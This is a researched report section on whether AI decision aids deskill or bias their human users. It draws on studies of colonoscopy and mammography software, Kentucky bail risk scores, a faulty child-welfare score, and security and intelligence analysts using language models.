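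The researchers calculated the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure the Norwegian quality register already used. Seven doctors were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
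| Experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but the gain apparently did not last. More than half of it remained in the average detection rate afterwards because three doctors, all with low rates from the start, did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase, which gave the better detectors more weight in the average. If every doctor had returned to his or her original rate, that mix of examinations would still have produced an average of 35.8%. The study's statistical model, which accounts for who did each examination, showed no change (odds ratio 1.03).

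These doctors were also still learning, and they should have improved even without AI during the average of 17 months between their first-phase and last-phase examinations. A flat result is therefore consistent with some never-skilling, but the trial had no comparison group to test this.

The experienced doctors are a closer match to the Polish ones. Their odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which corresponds to a range from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 2. The Norwegian result therefore makes a lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. Three of the six doctors did better after the AI than before it, and three did worse.

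Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may last only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, and disappear once the software is removed. Two other differences between the Polish and Norwegian studies could matter as much. AI did not raise the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate even while it was on. If they were ignoring the boxes it drew, they had no reason to become dependent on them. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, where AI finds most of its extra adenomas. If the Polish doctors became worse mainly at spotting polyps this small, the Norwegian results would not show a similar loss.

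### Rollout, trust and training

A much larger American study had a control group, unlike the Polish one, but did not measure unaided skill. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly chosen veterans' hospitals that received AI with 97 that did not. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

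These rates cover all colonoscopies after the devices arrived, so, like other records of assisted work, they combine the help from the software with any harm to the doctors. Dominitz and colleagues therefore describe the potential for deskilling as undetermined. The study does show that any harm was smaller than the benefit, at least while the AI was available. Across the almost 100 control hospitals and their more than 200,000 colonoscopies, the rate without AI changed by less than one point. A drop of 6 points is therefore more than ordinary drift would produce in a group that size, though the rate at four Polish centres could fluctuate far more.

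Doctors would probably not notice such a drop. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that 40% of surveyed endoscopists at the hospitals with AI said they saw no effect on their detection rate, although the average had risen by 4 points. Half complained of too many false alarms. Some worried about over-reliance and about new doctors never being trained to spot polyps themselves. An editorial warned that AI could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the trainee had to work without it.

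The little evidence on trainees is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six Polish endoscopists, some trained with AI and some conventionally, and reported better quality among those trained with AI. With only six people, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

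Whether the software harms doctors' skills may depend on how they use it. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had worked with AI, none of whom relied on it alone. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert. Mid-career doctors mostly did their own inspection and used the software as a second check, once they had learned which alerts to ignore. Most late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and switched the system off, though several tried it again every few months.

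Barkun and colleagues describe these differences as preliminary, but they fit the Norwegian results, in which only inexperienced doctors benefited. They fit the Polish results less well, because doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience should have been among the least likely to depend on the boxes, yet their unaided detection fell. Either the Polish doctors trusted AI more than the Canadian doctors did, or something other than reliance lowered their scores. Distraction is one possibility, although it might not persist on days when the software was off.

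### Why Poland and Japan may disagree

Pedersen's explanation is that the harm occurs only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI. This cannot account for the different results in Poland and Japan, because the Japanese doctors moved between rooms with and without AI for three years and did not get worse.

A temporary dip in performance could reconcile the two studies. Doctors who have just received a new tool may become less attentive on the days without it, then adjust once they notice that nothing is marking polyps for them. Such a dip would be visible in a three-month study but hidden in a three-year trend. This is conjecture, since the Polish researchers have not published later results from the same four centres.

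The doctors could also differ. The best performers declined most in Poland but improved in Japan. Regression to the mean should have pulled high scorers down in both countries, so the Japanese improvement is more surprising. Perhaps doctors who work closely with the developers learn from each box the AI draws, while others become less careful because they rely on it. Or the Polish doctors may not have changed at all, and the patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

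The Polish study is good evidence that unaided detection fell at these centres in the winter of 2021–22, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the fall. The Japanese study makes a large, steadily growing loss unlikely at similar hospitals, though it could have missed a brief loss or one that general improvement concealed. Together, the Japanese study and the Norwegian trial make it unlikely that lasting deskilling explains most of the Polish drop. A temporary loss of attention and a change in the patients both remain plausible explanations.

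Reviewers have been slow to weigh these studies together. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Polish result as an early signal and reports that its search found no other direct evidence on deskilling. By then, the Japanese study had been out for a year and the Norwegian study for four months. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) compares the Polish and Norwegian results and calls the evidence inconsistent.

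The reassuring results are weaker evidence about the bank analyst than they seem. The doctors in Poland and Japan still did about half of their examinations without AI, which is more unaided practice than most employers would schedule. The Norwegian doctors used AI for a few months at a time. Their software also left most of the work to them, since they still had to steer the camera, inspect the lining and decide what to remove. None of these studies tested anything like the situation of an analyst whose assistant drafts every page and who may go years without working through a file alone.

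## Mammogram software and risk scores: reliance on older decision aids over years

Radiologists, judges and child-welfare staff worked with computer advice for years before language models. Clinics, courts and cancer registries kept records of their decisions, so researchers can study hundreds of thousands of ordinary cases, including some in which the computer was wrong. The tools were much cruder than today's AI, but users had time to get used to them, and not all users came to rely on them more.

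### Mammogram software in American clinics

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. The software marked spots that might be cancer, and the radiologist decided whether each one needed a closer look. Few clinics used it until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying more for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, and puts its cost at more than $400 million a year.

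Most of the software's marks were false. In the most optimistic case that Lehman and colleagues consider, the software would help radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but the radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

In an early study of everyday practice, Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined records from 1998 to 2002 at 43 clinics in three states. Seven of the clinics used the software. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reports that the data covered more than 222,000 women, 2,351 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. With the software, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly clear) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*. False alarms therefore rose from 98 to 128 per 1,000 women without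 cancer. Biopsies rose by 19.7%, but the cancer detection rate did not change.

Some of these false alarms were probably errors of commission. But the radiologists were new to the software and might have learned to ignore false marks with practice. A follow-up in 2011 again found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. Lehman and colleagues still saw weaknesses in the earlier research because it studied radiologists early in their learning curve and included film mammograms, which were going out of use.

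### The same radiologists with and without the software

Lehman and colleagues therefore analysed 625,625 digital screening mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about four fifths of them read with the software. Cancer registries showed which women were diagnosed within a year, so the researchers knew which cancers the radiologists had missed. Of the 271 radiologists, 82 always used the software and 82 never did. The other 107 read with and without it, because only some of the sites where they worked had it.

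| Radiologists | Sensitivity with software | Sensitivity without | Specificity with software | Specificity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.3% | 87.3% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| The 107 who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% | 89.6% |

The first row has the same weakness as comparisons of heavy and light AI users, since radiologists who used the software may have differed from the others to begin with. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without the software removes fixed differences between radiologists, such as their training or how readily they call women back. The software looked worse in this comparison. The odds of catching a cancer were 0.53 times as high with it as without it (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

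The interval is wide because cancer is rare. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without the software. At about five cancers per 1,000, those would include about 230 cancers, and the radiologists missed about 24 of them. At the rate they missed cancers with the software, they would have missed about 38. The result depends on roughly 14 cancers. Lehman and colleagues also urge caution because it comes from a subgroup.

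Comparing each of the 107 radiologists with themselves doesn't remove differences between the mammograms they read with and without the software. They may have used it for the harder ones, as the researchers acknowledge. The main analysis adjusted for the year of the examination, but the researchers list no such adjustment for this comparison. If these radiologists did most of their unaided reading in the early years, other changes between 2003 and 2009 could have affected the result.

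The comparison also cannot show whether anyone's skill declined. Suppose a radiologist catches 90% of cancers without the software and 84% with it in 2003, but 80% without it and 74% with it in 2009. The gap is 6 points in both years, so a study that reports only the gap would not show her 10-point decline. To detect it, researchers would have to compare her unaided results at different times, as the colonoscopy researchers in Poland and Japan did with their doctors. Lehman and colleagues instead pooled the results from all seven years.

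The unaided readings are weak evidence against a large loss of skill. Half of the 107 radiologists used the software for at least 93% of their mammograms, yet the 107 as a group caught 89.6% of cancers without it, no worse than the 87.3% for all unaided readings. The evidence is weak because the heaviest users contributed few of the unaided readings, and some of those may date from before they had the software.

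The lower sensitivity looks more like automation bias, specifically errors of omission. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible growths abnormal if the software had not marked them. More recent single-session tests have found the same problem with cancers that AI misses. But Lehman and colleagues also cite a large 2014 experiment in which the marks had no effect on radiologists.

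Fenton and colleagues found more false alarms with the software, but in the later data specificity was about the same with and without it. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss false marks, although digital images or better software could also explain the change. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so any such learning was either quick or already complete. Radiologists can learn from false marks because they see them straight away, but when a radiologist and the software both overlook a cancer, she finds out months later, if ever.

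People might miss unmarked cancers because they search less thoroughly when they expect help. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested ways to prevent such misses, using rare targets, which people often overlook even without software. Participants who searched the image themselves before seeing the marks missed fewer targets than those who saw the marks immediately, and they raised no more false alarms. When participants could choose whether to see the marks, few did. These results fit the idea that marks discourage searching, but looking at an image twice may itself help. They are more encouraging than those of the Milan experiment, in which making an unaided first assessment barely protected radiologists against wrong advice.

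### Better results with newer AI in Sweden

Researchers and clinics have since turned to newer AI systems. The strongest evidence on these comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

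Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

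The gain was smaller for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, but the difference could be due to chance. Together, these figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have saved lives, or some might never have caused harm. Either way, the rise in sensitivity overstates the reduction in interval cancers.

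The Swedish and American results are compatible. The newer AI is probably much better at finding cancer, and in Sweden it also determined how many people would read each mammogram. The trial compared this whole system with reading by two unaided radiologists. If the AI is good enough, the system can find more cancers even if the radiologists search less carefully than before.

The trial therefore measured the radiologists' performance with the AI and did not show how well they would read alone after years of using it. They also did 44% less reading, so they had less practice. And because most mammograms had one reader instead of two, one fewer person could notice a cancer that the AI had scored too low.

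### Kentucky judges and a fading effect

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides, often within minutes, whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. The state has used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. From March 2011, the algorithm added up points for risk factors such as earlier failures to appear in court. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. In June 2011, a new policy required judges to consider the risk level and recommended against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

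In the following months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) describes. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept.

This is unusually direct evidence that professionals can come to follow a machine's advice less over the years. However, the 2011 scoring method was used only until July 2013, so judges in 2016 were responding to a different algorithm. Release figures also show only whether judges followed the advice, not whether they were right to depart from it, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

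An average can also hide large differences between judges. In a study of reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the scores. If the average effect halved, every judge could be following the advice half as often, or half of them could have stopped following it.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reanalysed Kentucky's bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 to find out why judges had initially followed the advice. Compared with high-risk defendants, for whom the policy made no recommendation, low- and moderate-risk defendants became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, from a baseline of 31%.

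This increase could have two causes. Judges now had a recommendation, but some may also have started paying attention to the risk level, which they had been free to ignore. To separate the two, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the border between moderate and high risk:

- After the policy began, defendants just below the border were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail. Before it, when judges could see the risk level but had no recommendation, the difference was 6.5 points. The remaining 6.2 points are the most that the recommendation can explain.
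- At the border between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 9.9 points there after the policy began, about 2.0 points more than before it. Since 2.0 is about a fifth of 9.9, judges had probably been using the labels in about 80% of cases already.

After correcting for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. This is an increase of about 5 or 6 percentage points, because only 16% of defendants just above the cutoff avoided money bail.

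The recommendation affected decisions even when the score gave judges no new information. Defendants with minor charges and no risk factors were obviously low-risk, yet they too became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Albright thinks this may be because a judge who follows the recommendation shares the blame with its designers if the defendant commits another crime. The results fit this explanation but don't show what the judges were thinking.

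An analyst could have the same motive. She might sign a page the assistant wrote even though she doubts it, because a mistake made by following the bank's official tool is easier to defend than one made by overruling it. Training her to spot errors would not help, because she already suspects the error.

Judges who use risk scores to protect themselves may follow the scores only when it suits them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, describes judges under heavy caseloads and public scrutiny citing scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. In Kentucky, the recommendation was to be lenient, which may have given a judge little protection once a released defendant was in the news. That could be one reason the recommendation's effect faded, but the interviews did not test this.

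Other officials have kept following recommendations for as long as they had them. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman of US immigration detention, in which release rates fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations from its algorithm. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so the removal may not explain the whole drop.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

Kentucky's records cannot show whether judges were more likely to reject bad advice than good advice. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test this with child-welfare staff. These workers decide whether to send an investigator when someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the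 removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

Because of the fault, the tool treated some information about families as zero, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been. The fault had in effect seeded errors into real cases, which would have been unethical to do on purpose. The researchers analysed 11,802 referrals, with data from January 2015 to December 2017, and left out those that staff were required to investigate.

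The tool changed which families staff investigated. The overall share investigated stayed at around 45%, probably because the county had a fixed number of investigators. But among families whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory label, the share rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this increase as persistent, so there was no sign of the Kentucky pattern in the first 17 months.

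Staff still used their own judgement. They investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory label, but 57% of those who had it by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The county went on to provide services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Staff therefore seem to have recognised many of the families who needed help.

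Staff resisted the mistaken labels somewhat, but they still investigated 57% of the mislabelled families. That was higher than the average rate for all families and almost the same as the 58% for the highest-risk families before the tool arrived. Some of the mislabelled families may have had correct scores just below 18, in which case many of these investigations were reasonable. The study cannot show how many families were investigated only because of the fault.

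A score counted as wrong only if correcting the input data would have changed it, and staff could still look up the correct data in the county's records. They might have done much worse if the model had drawn a bad conclusion from the right data.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that all these workers had learned to screen calls without a score, and ask whether people hired later would do as well, which is the problem of never-skilling. The published results do not show whether staff got better or worse at resisting mistaken scores during the 17 months.

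Errors in Maryland's sentencing recommendations provide a similar test, though people made these errors. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that the mistaken recommendations changed the sentences judges gave. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of the study, judges were more likely to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders, and tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

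### Conditions that weaken reliance

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a tool's advice after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in prediction, where some error is unavoidable. Mammography and bail fit this pattern. Analysts do both kinds of work, such as finding out whether a shipping firm has a sanctioned owner and predicting whether a borrower will default. An analyst could therefore grow sceptical of her AI assistant's forecasts while still trusting what it tells her about documents.

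**Outside information.** The child-welfare staff could compare the score with the phone call and the county's records, which De-Arteaga and colleagues consider a key reason for the staff's success. But access to evidence is not enough, since radiologists always had the whole mammogram and still seem to have overlooked some cancers that the software did not mark. The caller told the child-welfare staff about the family whatever the score was, whereas a radiologist has to search for a cancer that nobody has pointed out. The bank analyst is more like the radiologist, because the register is in the folder but she has to decide to open it.

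De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions. Albright's results suggest that accountability can also increase it, if following the machine is the easiest choice to defend. In Allegheny County, staff needed permission to reject a mandatory label, yet they did not investigate 34% of the families who had one. The requirement evidently did not stop them from using their own judgement, perhaps because supervisors were willing to approve rejections made for good reasons.

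People can rely less on a decision aid without judging better. Albright, in an earlier paper that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. If analysts start to overrule their assistant more often, their employer should check which files they do this with before concluding that they have become more careful.

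People can learn only from the mistakes they hear about. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits another crime, but she never learns that someone she kept in jail would have stayed out of trouble. She could therefore lose trust even in good advice to release people, which might explain some of the fading in Kentucky. The bank analyst hears about false alarms, because a customer whose account she freezes by mistake will complain the same day, but a sanctioned owner whom the assistant missed will not. After a few years she may have learned to question the assistant's warnings but still have little reason to question the files it clears.

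## Security and intelligence analysts who use language models at work

So far this report has drawn on studies of doctors, judges and accountants, because few researchers have followed analysts themselves. The fullest published record of analysts in the narrow sense comes from eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' computer networks for intrusions. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 of eSentire's security analysts put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024.

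These analysts work in a security operations centre. Software monitors computers and raises an alert when something matches a suspicious pattern, and an analyst decides whether the alert is an intrusion or harmless. For example, if an employee's laptop runs a long, garbled command at three in the morning, the analyst works out what the command does, checks whether the laptop then contacted a known malicious address, and finds out whose laptop it is. She then closes the alert or passes it to a senior colleague. Like the bank analyst, she judges evidence and signs a short report.

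### Ten months of questions to GPT-4

The 45 analysts volunteered after an internal announcement. Just over half did first-line work. Three were interns, and the rest had three to five years' experience. They used GPT-4 through a browser. The model had no access to the internet or to the company's systems, and company rules barred analysts from pasting in confidential data.

Three researchers labelled each question by its wording, its subject and the task behind it. For example, "What does this command do?" counted as a request to understand a function, with a command as the subject and command analysis as the task. The researchers first labelled 310 questions independently. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90 for wording, 0.82 for subject and 0.79 for task. They then divided up the rest and checked each other's work.

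Commands accounted for 31% of the questions, writing and editing text for 22%, and code for 11%. Lochner and Keplinger (2025), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, used software to sort ten months of the same company's GPT-4 use by topic, and found that about 40% of it was making sense of complex strings of text. This fits well with the hand-labelled questions, 42% of which were about commands or code.

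The number of analysts using GPT-4 rose from four in May 2023, when the record covers only two weeks, to 18 in July and 25 in February 2024. Daily questions rose from fewer than ten to more than 30. A minority of analysts drove this growth. Singh and colleagues counted 34 light users, ten moderate users and one heavy user, who asked about 600 questions, or nearly a fifth of the total. Thirteen of the light users stopped after a month or two. Use increased most among 11 analysts, so roughly a quarter of the volunteers became regular users. Even in February 2024, an active analyst asked only a little more than one question a day on average, which is not much exposure if the concern is loss of skill.

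Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether a file was malicious, in about 4% of their questions. For the approximately 950 questions about commands, the share was 3%, and those requests for a verdict came from seven analysts. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency whose researchers analysed the data, concludes that analysts preferred evidence and context for their own decisions. eSentire goes further and says the figure proves that analysts wanted to keep making the decisions themselves.

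It proves less than that, because GPT-4 could not see the customer's network, so asking it whether an alert was a real attack would often have been pointless. Analysts could also get an opinion without asking for one. When they asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risks and recommended a next step. In one answer that Singh and colleagues quote, it explained that a command was trying to log in without a password, which already gives an analyst most of a verdict.

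### What the logs leave open

The logs show what analysts asked, but not whether they accepted wrong answers or lost any skill. Singh and colleagues did not grade GPT-4's answers or measure the analysts' accuracy, though they noticed a few errors while reading the logs. One analyst gave up on GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row, and two others carried on despite apparent mistakes. If an analyst believed a wrong answer, the logs would probably contain no such sign of the error.

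The same questions could also reflect learning. An analyst who asks what a command does may then be able to read the next one herself, or she may stop trying. The logs could help distinguish the two, because an analyst who learns from the explanations should ask less often about kinds of command she has already asked about. The published results do not follow individuals in this way. The total number of questions about commands rose, but so did the number of people using GPT-4, so the total cannot show whether analysts were learning.

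In August 2025, CSIRO announced a follow-up based on two years of data and on analysts' accounts of their experience. CSIRO does not appear to have published any results from it as of early December 2026. CSIRO says it aims to learn how use changes over time and how the tools could improve productivity, so the follow-up may not test unaided skill either. Meanwhile, eSentire has built a system of several AI agents, so the GPT-4 chats reflect an older way of working.

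### Fieldwork in two security centres

*Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes how two graduate students joined a company's security team for about six months in 2025. The students handled alerts themselves and then built AI tools with the analysts. One tool wrote searches in the log system's awkward query language, another looked for the root cause of an incident, and a third tracked machines that had stopped reporting to the security software.

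A month after the students left, two of three analysts said the tools were still in use. One said that "it helps us learn more". Hahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysts used the tools as aids without depending on them. Three people's comments on tools they had helped to build are weak evidence for that, and nobody tested whether the analysts could still write the searches by hand. Hahn and colleagues call for systematic research on how reliance on language models affects analysts' long-term skills and judgement.

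Making the search tool work had a useful side effect, because the analysts had to write down investigation steps they had known only from practice. They kept putting this off until their director required it. Such a record could have helped the Finnish accountants when they lost their software.

The AI did more of the work in a second project, described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). The researchers spent 14 months in a university's security centre and built an AI agent called the Companion, which searched the centre's records, reached a verdict on an alert and drafted the report that closes it. Six experienced analysts tried it in the last four months. The results cover 108 alerts, of which three analysts handled 100.

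The analysts used at least part of the Companion's text in 98 of the 108 reports (91%), often almost unchanged, and filed the same verdict as the Companion in 72 (67%). Banstola and colleagues see the gap between these figures as evidence that analysts kept their own judgement while accepting help with the legwork. The direction of the disagreements, which can be calculated from the published counts, is less reassuring.

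| Companion's verdict | Alerts | Analyst agreed | Analyst's verdict was more serious | Analyst's verdict was less serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | – |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 2 | 26 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | – | 8 |

The analysts agreed with the Companion on all 38 alerts it called harmless. They may have been right each time, since most alerts are harmless and the analysts chose which ones to give it. But any intrusion the Companion missed would be among those alerts, and nobody checked them independently, so the table does not give a rate of automation bias. The results do resemble the pattern in mammography, where radiologists seem to dismiss false marks more easily than they find unmarked cancers.

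Many of the downgrades depended on local knowledge. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as harmless had the same cause, a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Such a service looks suspicious in isolation, but the analysts knew from working at the university that students often set one up. Most of the centre's analysts are students who stay for one or two years, and its managers gave the Companion only to people with at least six months' experience. Newcomers who started with the Companion might never gain the knowledge needed to correct it.

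The analysts were wary at first, using the Companion for only 1.4% of the centre's alerts in the first four weeks. After the researchers made it attach screenshots of the records it had consulted, use rose to 47.9% over the last four weeks. Analysts can use a screenshot to confirm what the Companion looked up, but not to find what it failed to look up. In one case the Companion invented a web address, and the analyst caught this by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues regard the catch as a sign of vigilance, but one detected invention doesn't show how many went undetected. Near the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." If that was literally true, this person had stopped practising unaided within a few months.

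### What security staff expect to happen

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations' security centres. The participants rated over-reliance the highest of five risks from language models. The interviewers had supplied the list, which may have made the risk more prominent, but a few participants admitted they did not always check the model's output. One manager predicted that people would skip a review because the model had worked well, then skip it again, until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing.

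Another participant expected analysts' skills to fade as map reading has. This was a forecast, and the interviews did not measure skill. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, studied 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work and found that many practitioners expect fewer repetitive entry-level jobs. Today's senior analysts learned much of their trade in such jobs, so having fewer of them could lead to never-skilling, where new analysts never develop those skills, even if current analysts keep theirs.

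### The CIA's AI "co-workers"

Intelligence analysts interpret information from spies, satellites and intercepted messages. In *AI and expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate because they cannot observe a foreign government's deliberations or an enemy's missiles for themselves. Readers of an assessment usually cannot repeat the analysis, so they rely heavily on the analyst to have done it properly.

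In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency would bring AI "coworkers" into analysts' work and that staff would eventually run teams of AI agents, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that he plans to have the AI coworkers in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The agency had just produced its first intelligence report without human involvement. It had tested 300 AI projects in the past year, and Ellis stressed that humans would keep making the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

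DiMolfetta's *CIA plans for ‘AI coworkers’, deputy director says* quotes Ellis as saying that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". It would help to draft key judgements (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit text and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. Ellis's distinction between drafting and thinking is hard to maintain, because analysts often discover while writing a conclusion down that their evidence doesn't support it. An analyst who starts from a paragraph drafted by AI can still reject it, but she has skipped the step at which she would have noticed such a problem.

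A draft also shapes how the analyst sees the problem. If the assistant presents a troop movement as an exercise, the analyst may spend her day judging what kind of exercise it is instead of whether it is one. Analysts who all use the same assistant may converge on the most common interpretation, even though their profession assigns people to argue the opposite case. A junior analyst who takes her questions to the assistant also has fewer long arguments with senior colleagues, and people learn to judge sources through those arguments.

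The agency's analysts are already trying out ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The piece lists open questions, including how much confidence to place in a machine's insight and how to distinguish AI synthesis from human judgement. The answers will also matter for research, because an agency that doesn't record whether a person or AI wrote each judgement cannot later tell whether its analysts or its software improved.

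The CIA does not intend to wait for such answers. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said that there is no risk-free approach to new technology and that the agency has to move fast, as DiMolfetta reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026). That position is defensible for an agency whose rivals are adopting the same tools, but it leaves little time to test analysts before the agency introduces its AI co-workers.

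### Why nobody has published a test of unaided judgement

No published study appears to have repeatedly tested how well intelligence or security analysts work without AI. The West Point experiment tested future officers in a single session, and the research on financial analysts in Italy covers only a brief loss of access to ChatGPT. Agencies may have run their own tests without publishing the results.

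Intelligence agencies would have good reasons to keep such tests secret. A test built from real cases contains classified evidence, which most outside researchers are not allowed to see. An adversary could also use the results to learn what the analysts tend to miss. Even at the university's security centre, Banstola and colleagues could not release the Companion's instructions, because these would reveal the limits of the centre's ability to detect attacks.

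Slow feedback is a harder obstacle, because a security clearance does not remove it. If an analyst writes that a government will probably fall within two years, it may take two years to find out whether it does. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of whether "probably" was the right judgement. The judgement can also change the outcome. A warning of an attack may look like a mistake if it leads to reinforcements that deter the attack.

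Sample size is another obstacle. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in a team's share of correct judgements from 80% to 74% at the usual statistical threshold, researchers would need about 770 judgements with known outcomes from before the fall and another 770 from after it. This assumes that the judgements are independent. The four Polish colonoscopy centres supplied almost that many unaided examinations within about half a year. A team of 15 analysts who each make ten judgements a year whose outcomes eventually become known would need about five years for each half of the comparison, and the team and its AI would both change in that time.

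### How far the medical findings carry over

Medicine is a better guide to automation bias in analysts than to deskilling. The table compares the tasks.

| | Colonoscopy and mammography | Security alerts | Intelligence assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on a false alarm | Usually within days or weeks | Often within hours, from the computer's user | Slow and ambiguous |
| Feedback on a miss | Months or years later, if ever | When the damage shows, if ever | Years later, if ever |
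| Repetition | Thousands of similar cases | Many similar alerts, with rare exceptions | Few cases alike |
| Ground truth | Laboratory results and cancer registries | Often only the analyst's own verdict | Disputed, and often a matter of probability |
| What the AI supplies | A mark or a score | An explanation, or a whole report with a verdict | A draft of the main conclusions |

In all three fields, people hear about false alarms sooner than about misses, so the medical finding that misses are the more persistent problem should also apply to security and intelligence analysts. The improvement with experience seen in medicine may not, because American radiologists could see immediately which marks were false, while an intelligence analyst may never find out which of her assistant's warnings were unfounded.

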